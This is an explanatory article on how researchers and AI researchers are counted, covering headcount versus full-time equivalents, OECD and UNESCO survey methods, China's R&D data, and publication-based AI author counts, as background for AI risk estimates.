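# How many scientists and AI researchers there are, how they are counted, and what the numbers mean for AI risk scenarios

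## What a count of researchers measures

Statisticians count researchers to gauge how much research a country, a company or a field can do. National statistical offices have counted scientists since the 1960s under common rules from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) spans the fields and industries that those offices track, so counts of AI researchers come mainly from think tanks, universities and data companies, each of which defines an AI researcher in its own way. Writers on AI risk use these counts, for instance, to estimate how much research would speed up if AI systems were added to the research workforce.

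Published figures for the number of AI researchers vary widely, both worldwide and for single countries. World totals from three companies, Element AI, Tencent and Diffbot, range from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. In July 2025, the research technology company Digital Science put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. The same month, a report from the UN's industrial development agency and the Shenzhen firm Dongbi Data put the number at 52,000, zhangxinyue (2025) wrote for the news site TMTPost.

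The gap is wider for the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in the US, Britain and Europe combined, which would put the US total below 30,000. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the US. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that 519,000 people in the US develop AI systems.

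Most of this spread comes from definitions. The clearest evidence is from Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, who applied two definitions to the same data. They count 519,000 people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. Under CSET's older definition, which included whole occupations, they count nearly 28 million, about 54 times as many and roughly one US worker in six.

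Even small differences in definition can change a count. Both Chinese figures are based on publications. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) names Digital Science's own Dimensions database as the source of its data, and Dongbi used what it calls high-quality papers. The difference between 30,000 and 52,000 probably comes from smaller choices, such as which papers qualify and whether student authors count.

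### Headcount and full-time equivalent

If ten university lecturers each spend 30% of their working time on research and the rest on teaching and administration, their headcount, the number of individual people, is ten. Their full-time equivalent (FTE), which measures person-years of work, is three. Both numbers are correct, but a figure for "the number of researchers" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure it uses.

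The OECD, in its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the rulebook for national research surveys, defines FTE as the hours a person or group actually spends on research and development (R&D) divided by the hours they would conventionally work in the same period. For a whole institution the sum is:

FTE = F + h / H

Here F is the number of people who work on R&D full time all year, h is the total hours that everyone else spends on it, and H is the hours in a standard full-time year. If H is 1,700, each lecturer contributes 510 hours, so h is 5,100. F is zero, so the result is 5,100/1,700, or 3.

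Some further rules keep the two measures consistent. Nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year, however long their hours. Statistical offices should also review anyone below 0.1 FTE, which is about 20 working days a year, and they should leave anyone they exclude from the FTE total out of the headcount too. Someone with a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research, and is active for only half the year, comes to 0.12 FTE, which is just above the threshold, and adds a whole person to the headcount.

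Headcounts can also count the same person twice. If two of the ten lecturers also consult for a company that reports its own research staff, the national headcount rises to twelve. The OECD acknowledges in the manual that such a total is closer to a count of jobs than of people. It prefers FTE for comparing countries and uses headcounts mostly to describe researchers by age, sex or qualification.

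All the AI figures above are headcounts, but statisticians usually give the world total of scientists in full-time equivalents (FTE). Dividing an AI headcount by that total therefore overstates the share of the world's scientists who work on AI, and the overstatement grows with the number of part-timers in the AI count.

### Researchers and R&D personnel

R&D is officially creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge or devise new applications of it. Under the OECD's five criteria, the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Within R&D, researchers are "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Managers who plan the scientific side of a project count as researchers too.

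R&D personnel is a wider group than researchers. It also includes technicians who run experiments and operate equipment, and support staff who serve a project directly, such as an accountant who works for one research team. It excludes people who help indirectly, such as security guards, canteen workers and the staff of a central computer department, even though R&D spending figures include their cost.

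*Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* (UNESCO Institute for Statistics, 2023) uses these definitions for the indicator the UN uses to track research capacity in every country, including those outside the OECD.

Confusing researchers with R&D personnel distorts comparisons between countries, because the share of R&D personnel who are researchers varies widely. The OECD reported in June 2026 that this share averages 68% in its member countries and the EU. It is 88% in Sweden, 55% in Switzerland and 42% in China, the only economy in the database where researchers are a minority. Counting R&D personnel instead of researchers therefore roughly doubles China's total relative to Sweden's.

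A similar distinction applies to counts of AI workers. An AI researcher produces new AI methods, systems or findings, while an AI practitioner uses existing methods to build or run products. CSET's count of 519,000 includes both. It probably includes many more practitioners than researchers, because it covers people who deploy models and even project managers who contribute directly to technical work.

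### Five tests for including a person

Official R&D surveys classify people by function, so a person counts as a researcher if the work she actually does is research. The OECD warns against deciding by job title, degree, seniority or type of contract. A "technician" who designs a project's experiments counts as a researcher for that project, and a "researcher" who only carries out someone else's design counts as a technician. CSET's newer definition also uses function, but it covers AI development rather than research. CSET read the duties in job advertisements as well as the titles, and found that 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers described AI development, compared with 66% for general AI engineers and 52% for data scientists. One advertisement for a generative AI engineer did not meet the definition because the job was to teach clients. Classifying by function comes closest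 to what most people mean by a researcher, but it is expensive because someone has to survey employers or read job descriptions.

Counting by occupation takes less work, because labour force surveys and censuses already put workers into standard categories. An analyst can pick the relevant ones and add them up for a whole economy. But this method treats everybody in a category alike. By CSET's figures, an analyst who counted every data scientist as an AI developer would be wrong about nearly half of them.

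Some analysts count only people with a certain degree, usually a PhD. The effect is visible in data from Stanford HAI, which first identifies AI authors and inventors by their output and then breaks them down by education. Only 42% of the US group hold a PhD, so a degree requirement would cut it from 220,520 to about 93,000. It would also reorder the other countries. Stanford's list covers neither China nor several other countries, and India comes second on it with 50,460 people, ahead of Germany with 48,520 and the United Kingdom with 34,370. But 51% of the British group have a PhD, 26% of the German and 19% of the Indian. Multiplying out gives roughly 17,600 in the UK, 12,500 in Germany and 9,300 in India, which falls behind Canada as well. (A category of "other" qualifications, from 11% of the group in the US to 24% in Germany, may hide some doctorates, so the new order is approximate.)

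A count based on published output includes anyone with a public paper, patent, dataset or model. Stanford's data, which come from the company Zeki, work this way. So does the study by the UN agency and Dongbi, which covered nearly 200,000 researchers and 100,000 high-impact papers, according to Peng's South China Morning Post article *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*. Anyone with the database can repeat the count, which is an advantage over surveys. But published output shows little about how much time people spend on research, and unless the analyst sets a minimum, someone with one paper counts the same as someone who has published throughout a career.

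A count based on demonstrated skill measures how many people could do research, including those whose present jobs involve none. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), for example, searched for people able to do machine-learning research among some 3 million employees of IT consultancies. It scored their LinkedIn résumés with keyword filters and language models, then combined the scores in a statistical model to estimate the probability that each person qualifies. Résumés that people write themselves are weaker evidence of skill than a work sample or an examination would be.

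### Five hard cases

The tests give the same result for a professor who publishes on machine learning all year, but different results for borderline cases. In the table, the degree test requires a PhD in computing or a related field, and the output test requires one AI paper or patent.

| Person | Function | Occupation | Degree | Published output | Demonstrated skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
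| Doctoral student in machine learning | Yes, with pay or a grant for research | Only with an employment contract | Not yet | Yes, after a first paper | Probably |
| Machine-learning engineer at a bank | For hours spent on new methods | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Radiologist with one AI paper | Only above about 0.1 FTE | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Data-centre engineer at a leading AI company | Depends on the department | Yes | Usually not | No | Depends on the skills in the search |
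| Company researcher who never publishes | Yes, at 1 FTE | Yes | Often | No | Yes |

The OECD spends more effort on doctoral students than on any other case. All of them in principle contribute to their university's research, but the OECD's convention is to include those with a salary or a grant for research and to decide on the rest according to their circumstances. Students who pursue only independent research are left out. Two countries whose students do the same work under different contracts can therefore count each student as anything from zero to one full person. This matters for AI because students do much of the research in any technical field.

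Whether the bank engineer counts as a researcher depends on how novel the work is. The OECD's manual lists developing risk models for credit policy as an example of R&D in banking, but it excludes business software built with known methods and existing tools. An engineer who spends one day a week on a new way to model defaults and four days keeping the old system running counts as 0.2 of a researcher. Under an occupation test, the same engineer counts as one whole ICT professional, and under CSET's definition, probably as one AI developer.

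In university hospitals, specialised care can count as research when it is clearly part of a research effort, but routine care cannot. A radiologist who helped with one paper over a few weekends falls below the 0.1 FTE line, yet in a database of authors she counts the same as someone who has trained models every day for ten years. Such people may not be rare, since Stanford HAI finds healthcare and bioinformatics among the most common specialisations of AI authors and inventors worldwide. Many of those people are surely full-time researchers, but an unknown share are occasional contributors like the radiologist.

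Under the official rules, computing staff such as data-centre engineers count as R&D personnel if their company dedicates them to an R&D project, but not if they work in a central computer department. Two engineers could therefore keep identical machines running for the same training run and be counted differently because of where they sit in the organisation chart. Even the engineer who counts will often be classed as a technician rather than a researcher, unless the job involves designing new systems. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita's definition is broader here, since it covers the engineering work of scaling and deploying a model.

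Of the five cases, the company researcher who publishes nothing matters most for AI. Her work is the most clearly research, but a count of authors misses her. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as size for several of their largest models. Output counts are therefore weakest for the companies that build the most capable models. They do include some company staff: the UN and Dongbi data that zhangxinyue reported list 992 researchers at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba. These figures are best read as minimums because they omit staff who publish no papers.

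Errors like these can cancel out in the total even when the count includes the wrong people. Suppose the student has a grant but no employment contract, and spends 80% of her time on research. The bank engineer spends 20% and the company researcher 100%, while the radiologist stays under the threshold and the data-centre engineer works in a central department. A count by function includes the student, the bank engineer and the company researcher, which makes three researchers or 2.0 FTE. A count by occupation also includes three, but with the data-centre engineer in place of the student. A count by published output includes two, the student and the radiologist. Similar totals from two sources are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that either one covers the right population.

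### Occupation against function in whole economies

National counts have the same problem. In its June 2026 release, the OECD reported counts by occupation and by function. Science and engineering professionals made up 3.7% of employment in the average member country in 2024, and information and communication technology (ICT) professionals another 3.1%. R&D personnel made up almost 1.6%, and researchers alone 1.1%. The two professional groups together are more than four times as large as the R&D personnel group. Part of the gap arises because the R&D figures are in FTE, while the occupation figures come from surveys and censuses of people. But part-time research can't account for most of the gap, and many engineers and programmers do no R&D.

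R&D personnel can also include people who are not science, engineering or ICT professionals, such as lab technicians, product designers and administrators. An analyst therefore can't estimate R&D personnel by multiplying the number of engineers and programmers by the same share in every country. Country rankings for the two groups are also very different. Science, engineering and ICT professionals exceed 10% of employment in Finland, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Among the countries whose data cover the whole economy, R&D personnel exceed 2% in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Korea, so only Finland is on both lists.

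ICT professionals have also grown faster than researchers as a share of employment. Their share rose from 2.0% to 3.1% between 2017 and 2024, or about 6% a year, while the share of researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% between 2015 and 2024, or under 4% a year. Using software jobs as a stand-in for research effort would therefore have greatly overstated its growth. This substitution is very tempting in AI, where job data are plentiful and surveys of research time are scarce.

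### Which population fits which question

A count is useful only if it covers the people the question is about. Two more groups matter for arguments about AI risk. Frontier technical staff are the researchers and engineers who develop the most capable models at the leading companies. AI safety researchers are people whose work is mainly intended to prevent harm from AI systems, though counts differ in which harms and employers they include.

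| Question | Population to count | Test and unit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of AI research | AI researchers, including those who never publish | Function, in FTE | Progress depends on the work people put in, and a headcount gives an occasional author the same weight as a full-time researcher. |
| Ability to build a frontier model | Frontier technical staff, including data-centre engineers | Function, in headcount for each company | A training run needs particular specialists together in one organisation, so a national total says little. |
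| Ability to run a weapons programme | Researchers, technicians and production workers with practical experience | Demonstrated skill, in headcount | A programme can fail for want of a skilled technician as easily as for want of a scientist. |
| Attention to safety | AI safety researchers, as a share of AI researchers | Function, in FTE for both groups | The share means something only if the same test and unit apply above and below the line. |

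## Counting all scientists from national surveys

The world had about 12 million full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers in 2023. This total is the sum of national survey counts, plus estimates for countries and years without a survey. Its largest errors probably come from a few big countries rather than from the many small ones that don't report.

### From a survey form to the world total

A national statistical office or science ministry surveys the companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits that do R&D. These organisations report how many research staff they have and how much time those staff spend on research, and the office or ministry converts the answers into full-time equivalents (FTE). According to Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, a few large organisations do most R&D, so statisticians keep registers of organisations known to do it and try to find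 those that are new or do it only occasionally.

The national figure then goes to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, which compiles the world total. About 65 countries already report to the OECD, the EU's statistical office or a network of Ibero-American and inter-American countries, and the institute takes their data from those bodies. Every June it sends its own questionnaire to the other 125 or so. Its staff check the answers, query anything inconsistent, and add up the researchers in each region. They divide by population to get researchers per million inhabitants, which is the figure the UN publishes.

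The institute has data for just over 140 of these roughly 190 countries. Many poorer countries also skip years because surveys are expensive. The institute estimates missing values only for its regional and world totals and leaves them blank in the country data. Adding up the country figures therefore gives less than the official world total.

### How the institute fills gaps

If a country has figures for other years, the institute interpolates or extrapolates from them. Suppose a country counted 40,000 researchers in 2019 and 60,000 in 2023. Linear interpolation gives 50,000 for 2021, which may be wrong, but the error can't keep growing past the 2023 survey. With extrapolation, there is no later survey to limit the error. Suppose another country also had 40,000 researchers in 2019, after years of 5% annual growth, and then stopped its surveys. Extending the trend gives about 48,600 in 2023.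 If the number had in fact stayed at 40,000, that estimate would be 22% too high. The newest years in the world series probably contain the most extrapolation, so their figures are the most likely to change later.

When a country has only a headcount, the institute estimates FTE by assuming a ratio of FTE per person, and that ratio varies widely. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, used UNESCO's ratios for each country to estimate R&D personnel in both units. Their totals work out at 0.57 FTE per person in the Middle East and Africa, 0.60 in Asia and the Pacific, and 0.91 in North America. Depending on the ratio, a country with a headcount of 100,000 could add 57,000 or 91,000 FTE to the world total.

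For a country with no data at all, the institute uses the unweighted average of its region, so a small country affects the estimate as much as a large one. Imagine a region where three countries report:

- 50 million people, with 100 researchers per million
- 30 million people, with 200 per million
- 1 million people, with 900 per million

The unweighted average is 400 researchers per million people, which gives an estimate of 8,000 for a fourth country with 20 million people and no survey. Weighting the average by population lowers it to about 147 per million and the estimate to 2,900. In practice, such estimates are probably too high as well, since countries that can't afford a survey tend to do less research than neighbours that can.

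Even so, this method has little effect on the world total. UNESCO's 2021 Science Report found that 88.8% of the world's researchers were in G20 countries, according to Science|Business, a news site on research policy. Nigeria, with about 230 million people, is one of the largest countries that Ayan and colleagues left out for lack of data. At the sub-Saharan African average of 88 researchers per million people, it would add about 20,000 researchers, which is under 0.2% of the world total. Tripling that estimate would raise the share to only 0.5%.

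### The latest total

The newest figures are in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). It gives 1,141 FTE researchers per million inhabitants in 2015 and 1,486 in 2023. Multiplying by world population, in millions, recovers the totals:

2015: 1,141 × 7,470 = 8.5 million researchers

2023: 1,486 × 8,090 = 12.0 million researchers

The population figures are rounded, but an error of 50 million people would change the result by less than 1%. The two totals imply growth of 4.4% a year, which matches the rate the UN Statistics Division reports.

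The 2021 Science Report gave a much lower total, 8.8 million researchers in 2018. Much of the difference between the two totals probably comes from revised data. To explain all of it, the number of researchers would have had to grow by 36% in five years, or 6.4% a year, well above the UN's rate. The new series has 8.5 million researchers in 2015, and steady growth of 4.4% a year would bring it to 9.7 million in 2018, about 0.9 million more than the 2021 report gave for that year. Countries may have sent in new or corrected figures, or the institute may have changed its estimates.

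Earlier editions are also inconsistent. According to the 2021 report, the number of scientists grew by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, which puts the 2014 total at 7.7 million. But UNESCO had previously reported 7.8 million for 2013. The number is unlikely to have fallen in 2014, so UNESCO probably revised its figures down between editions. To calculate a growth rate, an analyst should take both years from the same release.

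| Region | Researchers per million, 2015 | Researchers per million, 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Zealand | 4,952 | 4,864 | −2% |
| Europe and Northern America | 3,540 | 4,358 | +23% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1,393 | 2,100 | +51% |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 788 | 1,200 | +52% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 546 | 668 | +22% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 234 | 353 | +51% |
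| Sub-Saharan Africa | – | 88 | – |
| World | 1,141 | 1,486 | +30% |

The number of researchers grew by 5.7% a year in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and by 2.9% in Europe and Northern America. By 2023 each region had about 41% of the world's researchers, or 4.9 million, and the rest of the world had about 2.1 million.

The UN Statistics Division also reports that women make up 31.4% of researchers. That share is based on headcounts, while the 12.0 million total is in full-time equivalents, so multiplying the two would not give the number of women in research.

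### Missing sectors and old baselines

Some developing countries don't survey every sector, and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics warns that business in particular is sometimes missing. Ayan and colleagues report that in the United States, about two-thirds of the college graduates whose main work is research are in business. A country with the same mix that surveyed only universities and government would count only about a third of its researchers. The undercount is probably much smaller in most developing countries with incomplete surveys, because their companies do less research.

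Data from large countries have gaps too. China's business figures cover only the natural sciences and engineering, according to notes reproduced in *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, a page from the data company CEIC. China has also not surveyed R&D at private non-profits, although it has few of them.

Ayan and colleagues found that UNESCO's figure for US R&D personnel was extrapolated from data the National Science Foundation had supplied about 20 years earlier. Those data came from federal personnel estimates for government, and from a survey of people with doctorates for universities and non-profits. The US had 16.7% of the world's researchers in 2013, according to UNESCO's 2015 Science Report, as quoted by Bournemouth University. If the US researcher figure were wrong by a fifth, the world total would be wrong by about 3%, far more than the effect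 of leaving out Nigeria.

Ayan and colleagues also made an estimate from a survey of individuals instead of employers. In this 2017 US Census Bureau survey of college graduates, 3.4 million people reported R&D as their main work activity and 6.1 million as their secondary one. Another 11.3 million spent at least 10% of their working time on it. Ayan and colleagues converted these numbers to FTE by counting a full-time worker as 1 if R&D was the main activity, 0.25 if it was secondary and 0.1 otherwise, with lower weights for part-timers. This gave 5.65 million FTE, 2.6 times UNESCO's figure of 2.16 million for US R&D personnel.

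The weights are guesses, but they don't explain the whole gap, because full-time workers whose main activity is R&D already come to 2.99 million. Respondents probably also use a looser definition of R&D than employers do. Writers, editors, journalists and historians, for instance, made up 6.8% of those who reported research as their main activity.

Ayan and colleagues applied the US pattern to the other countries in their data, in what they call a thought experiment. UNESCO's figures for the 105 countries gave 14.3 million FTE R&D personnel, and the extrapolation gave 23.2 million FTE, or 35 million people. Including people whose secondary activity is R&D raised the headcount to 97 million. That figure is a rough guess at how many people do a substantial amount of R&D at work. It assumes that jobs elsewhere resemble American ones, and it doesn't show that the world has eight times as many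 researchers as the UN reports.

### China's personnel and China's researchers

China had 6.354 million FTE of R&D personnel in 2022, up from 3.247 million in 2012, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel*. Researchers make up 42% of China's R&D personnel according to the OECD, which gives about 2.7 million researchers. Using the average share for OECD and EU countries, 68%, would give 4.3 million. Counting all 6.354 million as researchers would give China 55% of the world total for 2022, which would contradict the UN's figure of 41% for all of Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

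The 42% share comes from the OECD's 2026 release and may not fit 2022 exactly, but older data suggest it has been stable. UNESCO's 2015 report put China's share of the world's 7.8 million researchers at 19.1% in 2013, or about 1.49 million people. *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018*, a US government compilation from the National Science Board, lists 3.533 million R&D personnel in China that year, so researchers again made up about 42% of the total. On these numbers, China's researchers increased by about 79% between 2013 and 2022, or 6.7% a year.

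Growth rates that start before 2009 are much less reliable. According to CEIC, China until then applied the OECD's definition of a researcher only in its independent research institutes and used an older UNESCO concept in other sectors. The National Science Board also warns that Chinese counts before 2009 don't meet OECD standards.

The change probably lowered the count. In 2010 UNESCO described China as "a hair's breadth away" from having more researchers than either the US or the EU, according to Physics Today's *China rises in R&D metrics* (2010). In 2015 UNESCO reported that China had passed the US in 2011, despite a downward readjustment of the Chinese figures. The EU was still ahead in 2013, with 22.2% of the world's researchers. If the new definition did remove people, a growth rate from 2005 to 2015 would understate how fast China added researchers. South Korea's counts before 2007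 exclude the social sciences and humanities, so growth rates that span 2007 overstate how fast it added researchers.

Recent Chinese data have also been in doubt. In May 2023 the OECD put China's R&D data for 2021 on hold and suppressed the indicators it had already published for 2019 and 2020 while it made enquiries (*Information note on R&D data on China*, OECD, 2023). After such enquiries, the OECD may confirm the data, mark a break in the series or find errors. Its June 2026 release includes China's share of researchers, so at least some Chinese data are back in use. Anyone fitting a trend through 2019 to 2021 should still check for a marked break.

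### A cross-check from published authors

Publication databases offer a check that doesn't depend on employers. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, used Scopus, a database made up mostly of journal articles. They found 15,153,100 authors who had published at least one item between 1996 and 2011. UNESCO's total for 2007, which falls within that period, was only about 6.4 million researchers. (UNESCO reported 7.8 million for 2013 and growth of 21% since 2007.)

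Both numbers can be right, mainly because they cover different lengths of time. A survey measures the research done in one year, while the author count includes everyone who published at any time in sixteen years. For example, a laboratory might always have ten doctoral students, each of whom stays for four years. If they all work full time on research and publish, a survey counts ten researchers every year, but the author count over sixteen years is forty.

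Most authors seem to publish in only a few years. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 58.2% had published in only one calendar year and 91.8% in fewer than eight. These shares imply that the average author published in 2.0 of the sixteen years if everyone published in as few years as their group allows, and in 4.2 if everyone published in as many as possible. Between 1.9 million and 4.0 million people therefore published in an average year, fewer than the 6.4 million FTE in the survey total.

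The survey total for a single year is higher than the author count partly because many researchers, especially in companies, publish rarely or never. Even among Americans with doctorates whose main work is R&D, 14% published nothing between 1990 and 2017, according to Ayan and colleagues. But the author count also includes occasional authors, like the radiologist in the previous section.

Author databases such as Scopus can also split one person's papers between several identifiers, which raises the count, or merge people who share a name, which lowers it. Ioannidis and colleagues checked by hand 20 random identifiers for authors who had not published every year. Thirteen clearly belonged to one person whose papers were all under that identifier, two belonged to people whose work was split, and five had names too common to be sure. They concluded that the total was probably close to 15 million,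 but with a sample this small the error could easily be 10% or more.

Only 150,608 authors, just under 1%, published in all sixteen years. They wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. The size of this group depends heavily on the rule used to define it, so it does not clearly separate the core scientific workforce from everyone else. Another 73,145 authors missed only one year between 1997 and 2010, and requiring one paper every two years instead of every year triples the group to 465,181.

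Authorship also doesn't show who did the work. A professor whose name goes on every paper from a large laboratory can stay in the continuous group for decades, while the students who ran the experiments drop out when they leave. The group underrepresents some fields and employers. Computer science and electrical engineering account for 6.9% of continuous authors and 9.7% of other authors, and industry accounts for 1.5% of continuous authors and 6.5% of others. A count of continuous authors would therefore be a particularly poor guide to AI, where companies do much of the leading research.

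### Fields of research, and why AI has no line

The official surveys sort research into six broad fields: natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical and health sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. Some countries report researchers by field, but the UN's world total has no such breakdown. The author data give a rough one. In a random sample of 10,000 authors from outside the continuous group, Ioannidis and colleagues assigned 21.0% to medical research, 9.7% to computer science and electrical engineering, 9.6% to other engineering and 8.9% to chemistry. They couldn't classify 12.4%. These shares are for people who published between 1996 and 2011, so they are a poor guide to company researchers and may understate computing's share today.

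AI is not one of the six fields, and AI research spans several of them. A university could report work on learning algorithms under natural sciences, robot control under engineering, and software that detects cancer in scans under medicine. Counting the researchers in any one field would miss some AI researchers and include many people who don't work on AI.

Classifying companies by industry and workers by occupation doesn't show who works on AI. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics lists a 2008 industry classification and a 2012 occupation classification among its standards. An industry classification puts a bank's AI laboratory under finance and a carmaker's under manufacturing. The OECD's occupation data group software developers with database and network professionals, whether or not they work on AI.

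Official surveys are also slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. The UN published its world total for 2023 in 2026, and that total may rely on older trends for countries without a recent survey. New companies are the hardest for statistical offices to find because they aren't yet on the register of organizations known to do research. A separate AI category would require countries to agree on what counts as AI research and employers to split their staff's time between AI and other work. If countries then changed the definition as the field developed, they would create the same kind of break in the data that makes China's older figures hard to use.

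The official totals are still useful for judging whether an AI count is plausible. The two publication-based figures for China in the previous section, 30,000 and 52,000 AI researchers, equal about 1% and 2% of the country's 2.7 million researchers. Both AI figures are headcounts, so AI's share of research time is probably lower, unless the counts miss many people who don't publish.

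## Counting AI researchers from papers and patents

Counts of AI researchers based on one year of published work range from under 20,000 to more than a million, depending on the method. An analyst makes the count in five steps: choosing a database, picking out the AI papers, separating authors who share a name, setting a minimum amount of published work, and assigning people to countries. Most of the variation comes from how the analyst picks out AI papers and where they set the minimum.

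### Choosing a database

Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of papers, authors and institutions. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, includes a paper if its title or abstract is in English. CSET's own series, which appears in Our World in Data's *annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), covers papers in English and Chinese. China publishes more AI papers than any other country, so an English-only database probably misses more researchers there than anywhere else.

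Databases can give different paper counts even for a single conference. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 4,036 papers in 2024 for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, while *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) gives about 4,500. The larger figure probably includes a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

Other gaps are much larger. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 23,135 papers from three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2000 and mid-2024. It identified papers by DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign, and excluded short ones. But the yearly figures in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* add up to about 22,400 papers for ICLR and NeurIPS alone between 2014 and mid-2024. That would leave fewer than 800 for ICML and all earlier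 years of NeurIPS, and ICML now accepts more than that in a single year. The set must therefore lack thousands of papers, probably because many have no DOI. It can still give a fair average for authors per paper if the missing papers have similar numbers of authors.

Databases can also count a paper twice, once as a preprint and once in its published form. This inflates the number of papers but not the number of authors.

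### Deciding which papers are about AI

The simplest rule for choosing which papers to count is to take everything from a list of AI conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found 12,026 papers in 2024 at five leading conferences: AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. Almost everyone who wrote them was doing AI research, but the list leaves out journals, smaller conferences and the leading conferences in computer vision and natural language processing.

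Stanford HAI instead uses software called the CSO Classifier, which matches each paper's title, abstract and other metadata to about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks for exact topic names, then for words with related meanings, then removes outliers and adds the broader field that each topic belongs to. By this method, there were about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, 21 times the conference count and 41% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex.

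A white paper by Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science gives an even broader count of 954,500 AI journal papers in 2024, according to China Daily's *China emerges as global powerhouse in AI publications, white paper says* (2025). Stanford HAI's chart shows only about 124,000 journal papers. The white paper is titled "AI for Science 2025", so its count probably includes many papers by chemists and biologists who use AI as a tool.

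Two classifiers can give similar totals and still select different papers. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 200,000 a year, which is within the range of Stanford HAI's yearly totals. But robotics makes up 15% of ETO's articles and only about 2% of Stanford HAI's 2024 publications. Stanford HAI counts AI within computer science, and many robotics papers probably fall under engineering. An author count based on ETO's articles would therefore include thousands of roboticists who would be missing from one based on Stanford HAI's.

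The growth rate also depends on which papers are counted. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, or 26% more each year. IJCAI didn't meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the growth. Stanford HAI's total grew by about 9% a year between 2013 and 2024.

### Separating authors who share a name

A paper lists names, and the analyst has to work out which names belong to the same person. *ICAConfPubs* (2026), a dataset of communication research papers, takes the easiest approach and treats identical names as one person. This may be good enough for a conference with about 2,000 papers a year. In AI it would merge many people, especially Chinese researchers, because different Chinese names often look the same in the Latin alphabet.

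Larger databases also compare employers, co-authors and topics, so they can split one person's record when she changes jobs or fields. Ioannidis and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that this had happened with two of the fifteen records they could verify. If each of those two people had two records, the fifteen records were equivalent to fourteen people, and the count was about 7% too high. That error is small compared with the 21-fold effect of choosing which papers to count. But a quarter of the sample had names too common to verify, and that share is probably higher in AI.

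### Setting an activity threshold

Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers with four authors each, and 200 people have one paper while 50 have four. The conference then has 250 authors. Counting only people with at least two papers would cut that number by 80%, to 50, but those 50 people fill half of the 400 places on the author lists.

Counting authors without a threshold can overstate the size of the field. Around 2013, Sinick and a co-author looked up author counts on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies AI risk. Microsoft Academic Search, a database that has since closed, listed 260,000 authors in AI and 1.6 million in computer science, probably because it included anyone who had ever published. By comparison, the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, a professional body for part of the field, had about 7,000 members. They concluded that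 paper counts were a better guide to the amount of research than author counts.

Publication thresholds can exclude active researchers in a fast-growing field. Most scientific authors publish in only one year, as the previous section described, and many of them have left research. But in AI, an unusually large share of these authors are probably newcomers who haven't had time to publish again. A rule that requires papers in two different years would leave out every doctoral student who started publishing this year, including those who work on AI full time.

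### Assigning people to countries

If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, Stanford HAI counts it once for each country, a method called whole counting. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting, which divides the credit between the countries, for instance two-thirds to the US and one-third to China. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with people abroad. Counting people instead of papers avoids this problem but requires a rule for researchers who moved during the period or have posts in two countries.

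Missing addresses cause a larger error. In 2024, 39% of the AI publications counted by Stanford HAI had no known country. China's share was 17.8%, but it would be 29% if the unknown papers were split between countries in the same proportions as the rest, and 57% if they were all Chinese. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that the Fudan white paper also gives China 29%, with 273,900 publications. This lends a little support to the 29% estimate, although the white paper covers a much larger set of papers.

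The gaps also distort trends. Stanford HAI reports that the US share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, but the share with no known country jumped the same year, probably because the metadata changed. Some of the US decline may therefore come from missing addresses.

### Converting papers into authors

An analyst who has only a count of papers can estimate the number of authors:

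authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of authorships, which counts a person once for each paper they wrote. Dividing that by the average number of authorships per person gives the number of people. In the example above, this is 100 × 4 ÷ 1.6 = 250 people.

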